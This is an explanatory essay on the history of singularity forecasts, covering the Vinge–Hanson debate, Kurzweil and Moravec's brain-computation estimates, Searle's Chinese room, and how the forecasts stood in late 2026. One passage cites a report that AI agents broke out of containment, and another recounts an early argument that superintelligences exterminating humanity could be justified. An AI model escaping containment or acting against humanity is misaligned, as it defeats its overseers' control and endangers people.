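After Vinge softened his wording, Hanson called timing the central issue. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that if our descendants kept improving their technology for another billion years, they might build minds we could hardly picture. Vinge expected such minds within a few decades and a transformed world a few years later. He still relied mainly on a comparison with evolution, arguing that computers would outpace human imagination just as imagination had outpaced natural selection. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on economic growth.

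Finney replied that computers still made up too small a share of the world's thinking power to show an effect, but that they might provide most of it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then, an economy that grew as fast as total computing power might double every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

In his written comment, Hanson had also attacked the idea that each improvement in intelligence makes the next one quicker. Imagine an engineer who redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter, and suppose the first redesign takes a week. If every later redesign is equally difficult, each takes slightly less time than the one before, and the total is

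1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 weeks,

so intelligence becomes infinite in about two years. If each redesign is 1 per cent harder than the last, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra intelligence. Every step then takes a week, and growth is steady. If each is 2 per cent harder, growth slows down.

Hanson thought tasks usually get harder because people make the easy improvements first. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Computers had made chip designers much more productive, but Moore's law had not sped up because chips had become harder to design. These examples show that rising difficulty can offset gains in intelligence. They are weaker evidence about a mind that can rewrite itself, since the people involved could not redesign a brain.

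Max More had no doubt that researchers would eventually build a machine as intelligent as a person, but he questioned whether that would lead to one far more intelligent than people. He noted that the world already contained billions of human-level minds, including cognitive scientists, and they had not worked out how to make anyone much smarter. A fast machine might outpace one scientist, but a community of scientists can divide up the work. His comparison works less well when the work can't be divided, as in a long chain of reasoning where each step depends on the one before. There, one fast thinker would beat many slow ones.

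More also thought that the rest of the world would hold a superintelligence back, because it would have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies. Firms had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with improvements in intelligence taking years, decades or even centuries. Vinge still thought the transition would be very fast, but he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer.

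Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, made the same kind of objection in mathematical terms. He wrote that any singularity disappears if one adds a simple "resistive term", and that in practice there is always resistance. For example, a quantity *x* that grows at the rate *x*² reaches infinity in a finite time, but if a small resistance reduces the rate to *x*² − *x*³/1000, it levels off at 1,000. Growth could still stop either just above the human level or far beyond it, so resistance alone does not show that change will be modest. Benford also expected most of humanity to take no part, and thought those who went ahead would still need protection from everyone else's anger. Vinge suspected that those who went ahead would soon have their own infrastructure.

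Nielsen doubted that superhuman machines would take over. He wrote that very intelligent people often have no wish to rule; the physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant form of life because they mostly don't compete for the same things. Vinge found the comparison interesting and suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live on a neutron star, where data could move faster, though some second-rate ones might unfortunately remain on Earth. People have wiped out many species without wanting to rule them, just by using their land, so a lack of ambition in the machines would not be enough to keep humans safe.

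The Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg asked whether the first group to get the new technology would leave everyone else behind. A group with better tools can usually get the next tools sooner. But technology also spreads through trade and published research. Swedes nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, but by 1998 a sizeable share of them owned one. Sandberg noted that even nuclear weapons had not let the United States control everyone else. He thought a small group could hardly get far ahead in every field, since it would lack specialists. This is a good argument about human groups, but it is less certain to hold for a group whose machines could become specialists in any field.

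On 18 September Hanson questioned Yudkowsky's argument that computer speed would double faster and faster once programs were designing the computers. He pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time, and he didn't expect twice as many chip researchers to halve it. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback, and that it was not plausible as a literal scenario. He expected a singularity mainly because he thought he could bring one about. He believed he could produce a superhuman intelligence within five years if he had a computer as powerful as a brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

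Hanson had wanted Vinge to defend his own claims. Early in the discussion, he wrote that if Vinge couldn't or wouldn't, he would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. On 11 September Yudkowsky (1998) answered that Vinge was busy and that other people's analysis should count too. On 16 September, two days before the exchange about computer speed, Hanson gave up. He wrote that he had assumed Vinge had a specific theory, but that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This was a little harsh, since Vinge had listed several mechanisms and said which he thought most likely. But Vinge had offered only analogies to show that the change would take weeks instead of decades. The definition of the singularity also remained unsettled, and More still gave three definitions in a later exchange,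 *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*.

### Hanson's model of economic growth

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) worked out what would have to happen for the whole economy to grow extremely fast. By his figures, computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, while consumption per person doubled about every 35 years.

His model treats everything that helps people make things, including machines, skills and research, as one stock of capital. People use part of it to produce goods and the rest to produce more capital. Let *s* be the share that produces more capital and *A* the yearly return on it. Let *g* be the growth of consumption per person and *n* the growth of population. Total growth is the invested share times its return:

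*g* + *n* = *sA*.

Investors keep only a fraction *i* of the return, because other people benefit too, for instance by copying an invention. They invest only if their part makes up for their impatience, *p*, and for the fact that extra goods will mean less to them when they are richer. With Hanson's standard assumption about risk, that condition is

*iA* = *p* + *g*.

Combining the two equations, and writing *σ* for *s*/*i*, gives

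*g* + *n* = *σ*(*p* − *n*) / (1 − *σ*).

As *σ* approaches 100 per cent, the denominator approaches zero and growth rises sharply. The table uses Hanson's figures of 3 per cent a year for impatience and 1.4 per cent for population growth.

| *σ* | Total growth per year | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (Hanson's estimate for 1995) | 3.4% | about 20 years |
| 90% | 14% | about 5 years |
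| 99% | 158% | about 5 months |

Hanson estimated that *σ* rose from 34 per cent in 1825 to 50 per cent in 1905, or about 0.2 percentage points per year. At that pace, the remaining 32 points would take another 160 years, so he placed a possible singularity around 2150, more than a century after Vinge's window.

That date deserves little weight. Bostrom pointed out that it depended on only three usable data points, since Hanson called his figure for 1750 very crude. He also suggested that people might have begun to save more because saving had become safer, with less risk of plague or of a monarch seizing the money. Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was "especially problematic" and said he was already working on a different model.

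The conditions he set for fast growth have held up better. For growth to be fast, a new technology must greatly raise the return on the worst investment anyone makes, not only on the best ones. When an opportunity looks unusually profitable, rivals race to exploit it, and the cost of racing uses up the extra profit. The technology must also avoid bottlenecks. Even if generating electricity were free, household bills would not fall very much, because most of the price pays for delivery.

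Bostrom replied that superintelligence and nanotechnology together would be useful in almost every kind of work. Hanson agreed that this was possible, but doubted that early breakthroughs in either would quickly lead to more advanced ones. The underlying question is whether a machine mind is one more input, like cheap electricity, or can replace almost every other input, including the people who would otherwise be the bottleneck. The model can't be used to answer this because it takes the effect of technology on returns as given.

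### Hope as a reason for belief

The novelist David Brin placed Vinge in a long tradition of people who hoped to rise above the human condition. Earlier generations had looked to prayer and moral discipline, and more recent ones to Marxism, Freud's psychology, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. Brin thought such hopes often came with contempt for ordinary society. He still thought a singularity highly likely, because the alternatives were self-destruction or a retreat into traditional society, a prospect he found "simply too awful to accept". That is a reason to want a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one will happen. Vinge answered by admitting his own bias. He suspected he had taken up the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy some inner need.

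Alexander Chislenko, another transhumanist, warned that people always fix on whichever trend is about to peak. They had plotted population and then energy use, and both had slowed down. They then turned to expansion into space and, before that could slow down, to computer memory and speed. He and his son had once calculated when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Chislenko also thought a program as clever as an insect, on a computer a million times more powerful, would yield only "a lot of very fast insects". Vinge accepted the warning about trends but thought computing deserved special attention because it had a plausible connection to superhuman intelligence.

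Broderick, who called the singularity "the Spike" after the shape of the curve, was unsure whether it was a forecast or a new religion. He reported that Sandberg had found three meanings of "singularity". In a *Transcension*, people become something completely different and unknowable. An *Inflexion Point* is where progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. A *Prediction Horizon* is the date beyond which the future is too strange to foresee. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of the three because it makes people feel helpless and ends discussion, much as saying "It is the Will of God" does.

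Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, rated the "bogosity" of claims from 0, for established science, to 10, for the flat Earth, and gave the supposed curve of progress towards superhuman minds a 5. He took the speed at which computers were finding larger prime numbers as support for Moore's law. But the recent record primes came from a project that pooled volunteers' machines, so the speed also depended on how many people had joined.

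His boldest example was the systems expert Dan Clemmensen, who forecast a singularity before 1 May 2006. In Clemmensen's scenario, a student improves a decision-support program at two in the morning, uses it to improve itself, and is running it across the whole web by six. Hanson called this "wishful thinking", and no such event happened by that date. Clemmensen had also argued that nobody should believe a forecast made ten years ahead, including his own, because most of the necessary progress would come in the final year. If he was right about that, the lack of visible progress in the years before 2006 was not evidence against his forecast.

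Yudkowsky was the most enthusiastic of the 13. He wrote that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity, and that every intelligent species reaches one unless it dies out first. His T-shirts said "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target. He expected superhuman minds to understand what is good better than people do, so if they exterminated us, it would be for reasons we would accept if we were as clever. This assumes that morality consists of truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind will discover and obey. Yudkowsky admitted that if this assumption was false, he "could be suicidally wrong". Bostrom's park-bench maker illustrates how he could be wrong. Yudkowsky later abandoned the view and became one of the best-known people warning about AI.

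Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment, and said this should make him careful. He noticed that Yudkowsky called the singularity both good and inevitable, and that many of the most successful ideologies had made the same two claims about their own visions, whether or not they were true. Together, the claims are persuasive because they make opposition look both wrong and pointless. Vinge added that both claims are sometimes true, and that people should compare their scenarios with events as they unfold.

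### Murphy's Counterpoint and the signs to watch for

Vinge also suggested how someone might tell that he had been wrong, by imagining an essay he would write in 2050 on why it had been obvious all along that no singularity could happen. He thought the most likely explanation was Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, the half-joking rule that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware. He introduced the rule in 1998, five years before his 2003 notes, and called his wording "a bungle" because he had not specified how to measure the effectiveness of software. In mid-September 1998 he ranked this failure as the second most likely outcome, behind a very sudden singularity emerging from large networks of small processors.

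If the Counterpoint held, the year 2000 bug, which threatened programs that stored years as two digits, would be the first famous case of large systems failing through many small faults. Vinge didn't think such disasters would prove much, since some would happen on the way to a singularity too. He preferred to look at how people built their largest systems. If they still relied on deterministic "software engineering", in which programmers specify exactly what a program will do, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, a singularity was probably on the way, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. He thought people would accept some unpredictability even where lives were at stake, as they always had with working animals.

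He also proposed two economic signs. The best research groups would no longer be severely short of scientists and engineers, and technology would put people out of work permanently instead of moving them to other jobs. Both signs are harder to interpret than a change in engineering methods, because a recession also leaves engineers available and workers unemployed.

The year 2000 bug caused only minor failures, after organisations had spent heavily on repairs. The biological sign did appear, roughly on time. In 2012, fourteen years after Vinge wrote, a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers went on to build their most powerful AI systems from such networks. They train these systems on examples instead of writing out the rules, and then have to study them to find out how they work. The same system can give different answers to the same question.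 Conventional software still runs most of the world's banks and aircraft, but the methods used to build the most advanced AI changed in the way Vinge had associated with an approaching singularity.

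## How did Kurzweil and Moravec argue for a date, and how accurate were the early forecasts?

Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec both estimated how much computing a human brain does, then projected the growth of computer power to find when machines would match it. Both made the argument in 1999 books for general readers. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and Moravec's *Robot* describes four generations of machines, the last of which could take over human work. Joy read both books and found them alarming. By late 2026, several of the two authors' forecasts had clearly failed, mostly those about gadgets and robots, but their dates for human-level machines could still prove right and looked much more plausible than they had in 1999.

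### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that an evolutionary process uses the methods it produced at one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. He added that as the process becomes more cost-effective, more resources go into it, and the rate of exponential growth itself begins to grow. Any one method, which he called a paradigm, eventually exhausts its potential, and a different method takes over. Kurzweil applied this law to living things and to technology, which he regarded as a continuation of biological evolution.

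Kurzweil's strongest evidence came from computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would make a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and it was doubling every year by the time he wrote.

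He then made a much bolder claim, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that the first hundred of those years would take only 25. His numbers come out if one counts each decade at the rate it reaches at its end:

10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100 years of progress in 25 calendar years.

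If the rate of progress rises smoothly instead, the first 25 years produce about 67 years of progress and the whole century about 15,000. That is still an enormous amount, so the slip matters less than the fact that nobody knows how to measure a year of progress. In 2001 Kurzweil thought the twentieth century had contained 25 years of progress at the current rate, and Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing humanity*, put the figure at 20. His evidence was a list of great steps such as the wheel and the World Wide Web. Anyone drawing up such a list remembers recent steps in more detail than ancient ones, which alone would make history seem to speed up.

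Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to nanotechnology. A Nobel laureate on a panel had said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed about the amount of work but said it would take 25 years, which would put their arrival in about 2026.

Kurzweil meant something milder by "singularity" than Vinge did. He meant change so fast that it ruptures human history, though he said growth rates would stay finite. He also thought people could say meaningful things about life afterwards, because the new intelligence would grow out of human civilisation and people would merge with it.

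### Kurzweil's brain estimate and his dates

In the 1999 book Kurzweil multiplied three numbers. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with about 1,000 connections, and each connection performs about 200 calculations per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

By Kurzweil's figures, $2,000 worth of specialised chips could do about 2 billion neural connection calculations a second in 1997. The brain was 10 million times faster, a gap of about 23 doublings. At one doubling a year, a personal computer would match it in about 2020, close to the 2019 date in his timeline.

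Kurzweil thought that scientists would have to scan the brain in detail and copy its methods into software before such a computer could be intelligent. He expected machines to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge who exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine could not tell which was which. The philosopher John Searle replied that a machine that passed might still understand nothing. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that a machine would pass the test by 2029.

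Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, kept the 2029 date and added a date for the singularity itself, 2045, which he also calculated. He now used a figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain, or about 10²⁶ for ten billion people, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in the mid-2040s. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would buy a billion such machines, adding a billion times the power of all human brains every year. No particular event marks 2045, and a factor of a million would have been an equally good threshold and given an earlier date. By Vinge's definition, the singularity would come with the first superhuman machine, which Kurzweil's own forecasts put much closer to 2029. Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, repeated both dates.

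### Moravec's retina and the guppy

Moravec had spent his career trying to make robots see, and he based his estimate on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a preview of a chapter of *Robot*, compared its circuits with computer programs that do the same job. The retina reports on about a million patches of the image ten times a second, and signals edges and movements in each. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

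1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives it about 100 million MIPS.

The advantage of this method is that it starts from a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers had reproduced. Its weak step is the last one, which assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does. Moravec knew this was risky. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size, which gave an estimate a tenth as large. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate was 200 times higher than Moravec's later one. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it takes 16 years to get from the lowest of these three estimates to the highest.

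In 2000 Moravec wrote that a computer of 1,000 MIPS matched a guppy. Matching a human brain would take 100 million MIPS, which is 100,000 times as much, or about 16.6 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, computers would go from matching a guppy in 2000 to matching a person in 2025. If power doubled every year, the date would be about 2017, and if it doubled every two years, about 2033. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) also expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

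Moravec's comparison with animals helped readers picture the curve but gave them no extra reason to believe it, because the date depends only on the speed of computers in 2000 and the estimate for the human brain. In a later version of the argument, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon*, he matched the guppy's brain of about 0.1 grams to the personal computers of 2008. He put the retina's circuitry at 0.02 grams, so on his own scale the guppy should need 5,000 MIPS, five times what he had said in 2000.

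Moravec offered one independent check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the check shows only that the estimate isn't absurd.

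Moravec's hardware forecast turned out well. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card, the RTX 5090, for $2,000, or about $1,050 in 1999 money. It performs about 100 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations per second. These operations are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions, but the number matches his forecast, and the year matches the guppy calculation. The card falls far short of the 2 × 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil expected in 2019, even counting the less precise arithmetic that is good enough for neural networks.

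### Four generations of robots

*Robot* gives dates for robots as well as computers. Moravec expected "universal" robots, able to run many different programs as a personal computer does, to arrive in 2010 and improve once a decade.

| Generation | Date | Computing power | Compared with | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | 3,000 MIPS | Lizard | Moves about, sees and handles objects, following fixed programs |
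| Second | 2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Learns from success and failure |
| Third | 2030 | 3 million MIPS | Monkey | Models the world and rehearses actions before taking them |
| Fourth | 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Human | Reasons abstractly |

A first-generation robot carrying a vase past a swinging door would break the vase every time unless someone had programmed it to handle doors. A second-generation robot would break a few vases and then learn to go around the door. A third-generation robot would simulate the collision beforehand and break none, and a fourth-generation robot could work out that someone should prop the door open.

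Each generation of robots has roughly 32 times the computing power of the one before, or five doublings in ten years. That is slower than the pace behind Moravec's forecast of cheap brain-level hardware in the 2020s, so the robots get brain-level computers more than a decade after such computers become affordable. Moravec was more cautious still in his *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robots*, which had robots beginning to rival human intelligence by 2050. Within about two years, he had thus published forecasts of the 2020s for computers and of both 2040 and 2050 for robots.

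### From a fast computer to a mind

Both men had to explain why a computer with enough power would think. Moravec argued from the history of robotics. The computers available to robotics researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS through the 1970s and 1980s, and their robots made little progress. Computing power began to climb in about 1990 and reached 100 MIPS by the middle of the decade, and robots then succeeded at tasks they had failed at before, such as driving long distances at speed. Moravec concluded that AI improves about as fast as the computers available to researchers.

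IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 100 trillion operations per second in 2005, and by 2013 a Chinese machine, Tianhe-2, had passed Kurzweil's higher figure. Neither was intelligent, so computing power alone was clearly not enough. Moravec had answered this objection in advance. He thought that the owners of a rare machine worth tens of millions of dollars would not tie it up trying to imitate one human being, and that progress would have to wait until ordinary researchers could afford the hardware.

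The neural network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 supports Moravec's argument. Its methods had largely been known since the 1980s but needed faster hardware, and it ran on two graphics cards made for video games. But Moravec's figure covers only the computing power needed to run a finished mind, not the computation needed to produce one. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. A machine with the computing power Moravec estimated for the human brain would need nearly a century to perform that many, and GPT-3 was well below human level in most respects.

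The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, raised the opposite possibility, that hardware might become cheap and plentiful before anybody found the missing idea. The discovery would then bring a sudden jump, because thousands of machines able to run it would already be in use. In that case, the date when hardware matches the brain would be only the earliest date for machine intelligence, which could come much later.

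### Do the curves flatten?

Theodore Modis, a physicist who had turned to forecasting, objected that nothing grows exponentially for ever. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply until they run short of grass. Their numbers follow an S-shaped curve, the logistic, in which growth depends on how much room is left:

growth rate = *r* × (1 − *x*/*K*).

Here *x* is the present size, *K* the ceiling and *r* the rate of growth without crowding. At half its ceiling, the population grows half as fast as an exponential would. At 1 per cent of its ceiling, it grows only 1 per cent more slowly, and few data sets are good enough to show so small a difference. Someone looking at the early part of the curve therefore can't tell whether there is a ceiling, or where it is.

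In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis collected thirteen lists of turning points between the big bang and the present. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the spacing between them and preferred the logistic. It implied that the pace of change had already peaked and would now decline, and that the universe was about halfway through its life. That is a large claim to base on lists of milestones, which, like Kurzweil's, depend on someone's judgment of what counts as a turning point. Modis continued to argue against the singularity, and in 2012 published a chapter called *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*.

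Kurzweil accepted that each paradigm follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide. But he counted the integrated circuit as the fifth paradigm in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each time progress in one paradigm had slowed, another had taken over, and he expected a sixth to do the same.

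This reply fits the history well, but it leaves a gap in the forecast, because five successful transitions between paradigms do not guarantee a sixth. Even a ten-year gap between two paradigms would delay every predicted date by ten years. A chain of S-curves can also form one large S-curve, which is how Modis interpreted his data.

Later events partly supported each of them. Kurzweil wrote that circuits run twice as fast when engineers halve the space between their parts, but clock speeds stopped rising in about 2005 because faster chips overheated. Chipmakers turned to doing many calculations side by side, and graphics cards, built that way for games, became the main hardware for AI. This looks like one of the handovers between technologies that Kurzweil described, though the new chips are still integrated circuits. But the acceleration he saw in his graph did not continue. Between his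 $2,000 worth of chips in 1997 and the $2,000 card of 2025, computing power doubled 15 to 16 times, or about once every 22 months. Growth stayed exponential, at roughly half the speed he expected. Modis's forecast that change in general would slow down is harder to judge, but the speed of AI progress in 2026 does not support it.

### The forecasts in late 2026

The table covers dated forecasts from 1993 to 2005.

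| Forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | Within 30 years of 1993; surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | The 30 years ended in March 2023 without it; the wider window is open |
| Kurzweil: glasses and contact lenses write displays onto the retina, and computers disappear from view | 2009 | Wrong |
| Moravec: general-purpose household robots | 2010 | Wrong |
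| Kurzweil: a $1,000 computer matches the brain | 2019 | Wrong by a factor of 100 or more, on his own estimate of the brain |
| Moravec: cheap hardware matches the brain | 2020s | Right, on his own estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil: self-replicating nanomachines | About 2026 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: human-level machines | 2029 | Open, and plausible |
| Moravec: robots that reason like people | 2040 | Open |
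| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

Kurzweil had also expected the displays of 2009 to provide full-immersion virtual reality. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own forecasts for 2009 and judged 86 per cent correct or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong later recruited volunteers to grade Kurzweil's forecasts for the same year, and they judged fewer than half true. Moravec was right that a robot vacuum cleaner would come first, since the Roomba went on sale in 2002, but no robot on sale in 2010 could also wash dishes and make beds.

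The most important forecasts are still open, and the evidence on them changed quickly in 2026. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, counted in a skilled person's working time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public systems at up to 27 hours on mostly software tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and found that this length doubled roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had given a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for the period since 2023. A runaway would shorten the doubling time in this way, but part of the change may come from the tasks used, since METR's estimate had already dropped from 165 days to 131 when it revised its test in January.

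Mathematics is the clearest case of machines passing people. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) called the best systems superhuman at solving open problems and counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems as resolved in six months. On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem of all. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalled sceptical colleagues saying they would start to worry about AI takeover when AI agents broke out of containment and solved the great mathematical problems. He reported that both had happened.

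People still do many things better than AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam objects to the time measurements, arguing that tasks with checkable answers overstate what AI can do and that the gap between such tests and real work is growing. He relies on company figures such as those in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), where agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By that measure, agents succeed half the time on tasks of around three hours, about a ninth of METR's best figure. At METR's rate of doubling, a ninefold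 gap amounts to less than a year of progress. The gap would matter more if Naam is right that it is widening, although OpenAI's own success rate on these tasks had doubled since March.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the remaining gap will close soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI in 2027 that could replace the best human AI researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance at 35 to 65 per cent that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens, Vinge's window and Kurzweil's 2029 will both have been right, though Kurzweil will have been slightly cautious. The pace of progress they now believe AI has produced surprised these forecasters too, since even their most aggressive model three months earlier gave it less than a 4 per cent chance.

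Even if Kurzweil and Moravec's dates prove right, they misjudged how AI would develop. They plotted how much computing power $1,000 would buy, but AI companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars training their best systems on tens of thousands of chips. If the companies had waited until a $1,000 machine could do the training, AI would have come much later. Kurzweil also expected the software to come from brain scans. The engineers who built the language models took a loose idea from neurons and got the rest by training on an enormous quantity of human writing, which nobody had collected in digital form when he made the forecast.

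Moravec also got the order wrong. His four generations of robots follow the order of evolution, with reasoning last. But the machines that prove theorems in 2026 have no bodies, and their makers did not first build robots with the abilities of a lizard or a mouse. Moravec had reason to expect this, since he had remarked in *Mind Children* that it is much easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving.

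The futurists did better on the feedback loop that Good had described. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. People still directed the work and used AI mostly as an assistant, so this loop is weaker than Good's, but it is the same mechanism and the first step in Kurzweil's law.

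## Why did many scientists and philosophers doubt that thinking machines were near?

The sceptics of the 1990s disagreed about what was wrong with the forecasts. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, and Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, argued that no computer could have a mind, however fast it ran. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had helped develop virtual reality, thought programmers could not write the necessary software. Others doubted that anyone would pay for superhuman machines, or were sceptical because AI researchers had often been wrong before. By late 2026 most of the practical doubts had proved wrong, but philosophers were still debating Searle's argument.

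### Searle's room

Searle published his *Chinese room* argument in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he meant it to show conclusively that digital computers cannot understand language or think. In his thought experiment, an English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rule book in English and two batches of Chinese writing, one containing background information and the other a story. Someone pushes in a third batch, which contains questions about the story. The man doesn't know what any of the batches are and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains, can recognise the symbols only by their shapes. By following the rules, he still hands back good answers in Chinese. People outside would think he understood Chinese, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that a computer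 running a program understands nothing either, because it also just matches symbols by rule.

Searle used the argument against Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in "I Married a Computer", his review in The New York Review of Books of 8 April 1999. Kurzweil had emphasised Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. Searle answered with a "chess room", where a man who can't play chess receives symbols that mean nothing to him, looks them up in a book, hands back others and wins his games. He thought Kurzweil was confusing simulating a mind with having one. One of Searle's favourite comparisons was with digestion, which a computer can simulate in every detail without digesting any pizza.

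Other philosophers also disliked the book's philosophy. In a *Science* review quoted in the Nature Institute's *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?*, Diane Proudfoot wrote that Kurzweil's blunders inspired "little confidence in his imaginings about the future". Colin McGinn, who reviewed Kurzweil and Moravec together for *The New York Times*, doubted their claims about consciousness but left their technical forecasts mostly unchallenged.

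Most defenders of AI replied to Searle that the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. His opponents said that the man's brain would then be running a second mind, which understood Chinese even though he did not. The thought experiment can't settle this, because it rests only on an intuition about whether following a program could amount to understanding.

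That intuition may not be reliable. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, Moravec (1999) wrote that the argument showed a wide gap between the intuitions of traditional Western philosophy and the new sciences of mind. He estimated the brain's computing power at 100 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a man carrying out one step per second would need about three million years to reproduce one second of thought. Nobody has any experience of such a process to base an intuition on, though its size doesn't prove that it understands anything.

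Kurzweil replied at length in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), a collection in which he answered four critics of his book, including Searle. The Discovery Institute, best known for promoting intelligent design, published the collection, and two of the other critics, William Dembski and Michael Denton, also criticized Darwinian evolution. Kurzweil accepted the reply that understanding belongs to the whole system, and he applied Searle's argument to the brain. A neuron only responds to chemical and electrical signals and does not understand English. If a system could understand only when its parts did, people would not understand anything either. Searle believed that brains produce consciousness through their particular biology, so a machine would need the same causal powers, but he could not say which biological features were responsible.

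The two men agreed that behaviour alone can't prove consciousness. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that any definitive detector of subjective experience would have philosophical assumptions built into it.

Searle's argument does not rule out very capable machines. He assumed a room that answers every question well, and the man in his chess room wins. If such a room could design better chips and write better rule books, Good's intelligence explosion could begin even if nothing in the room understood anything. Vinge therefore conceded too much in 1993 when he said that the singularity might never happen if Searle was right. The argument is a much bigger problem for uploading. If Searle was right, a computer copy of a dying woman might talk exactly as she had but feel nothing, in which case she would not have survived.

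Language models can now do roughly what Searle's Chinese room does, in Chinese and many other languages. This disproves the claim that no program could ever hold an intelligent conversation, which Searle never made, though some readers may have thought he did. People still disagree about whether such a program understands or feels anything, and no experiment has settled the question.

### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

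Searle allowed that a computer might simulate everything a brain does without being conscious. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose made the stronger claim that brains do some things no computer can simulate. He based this on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

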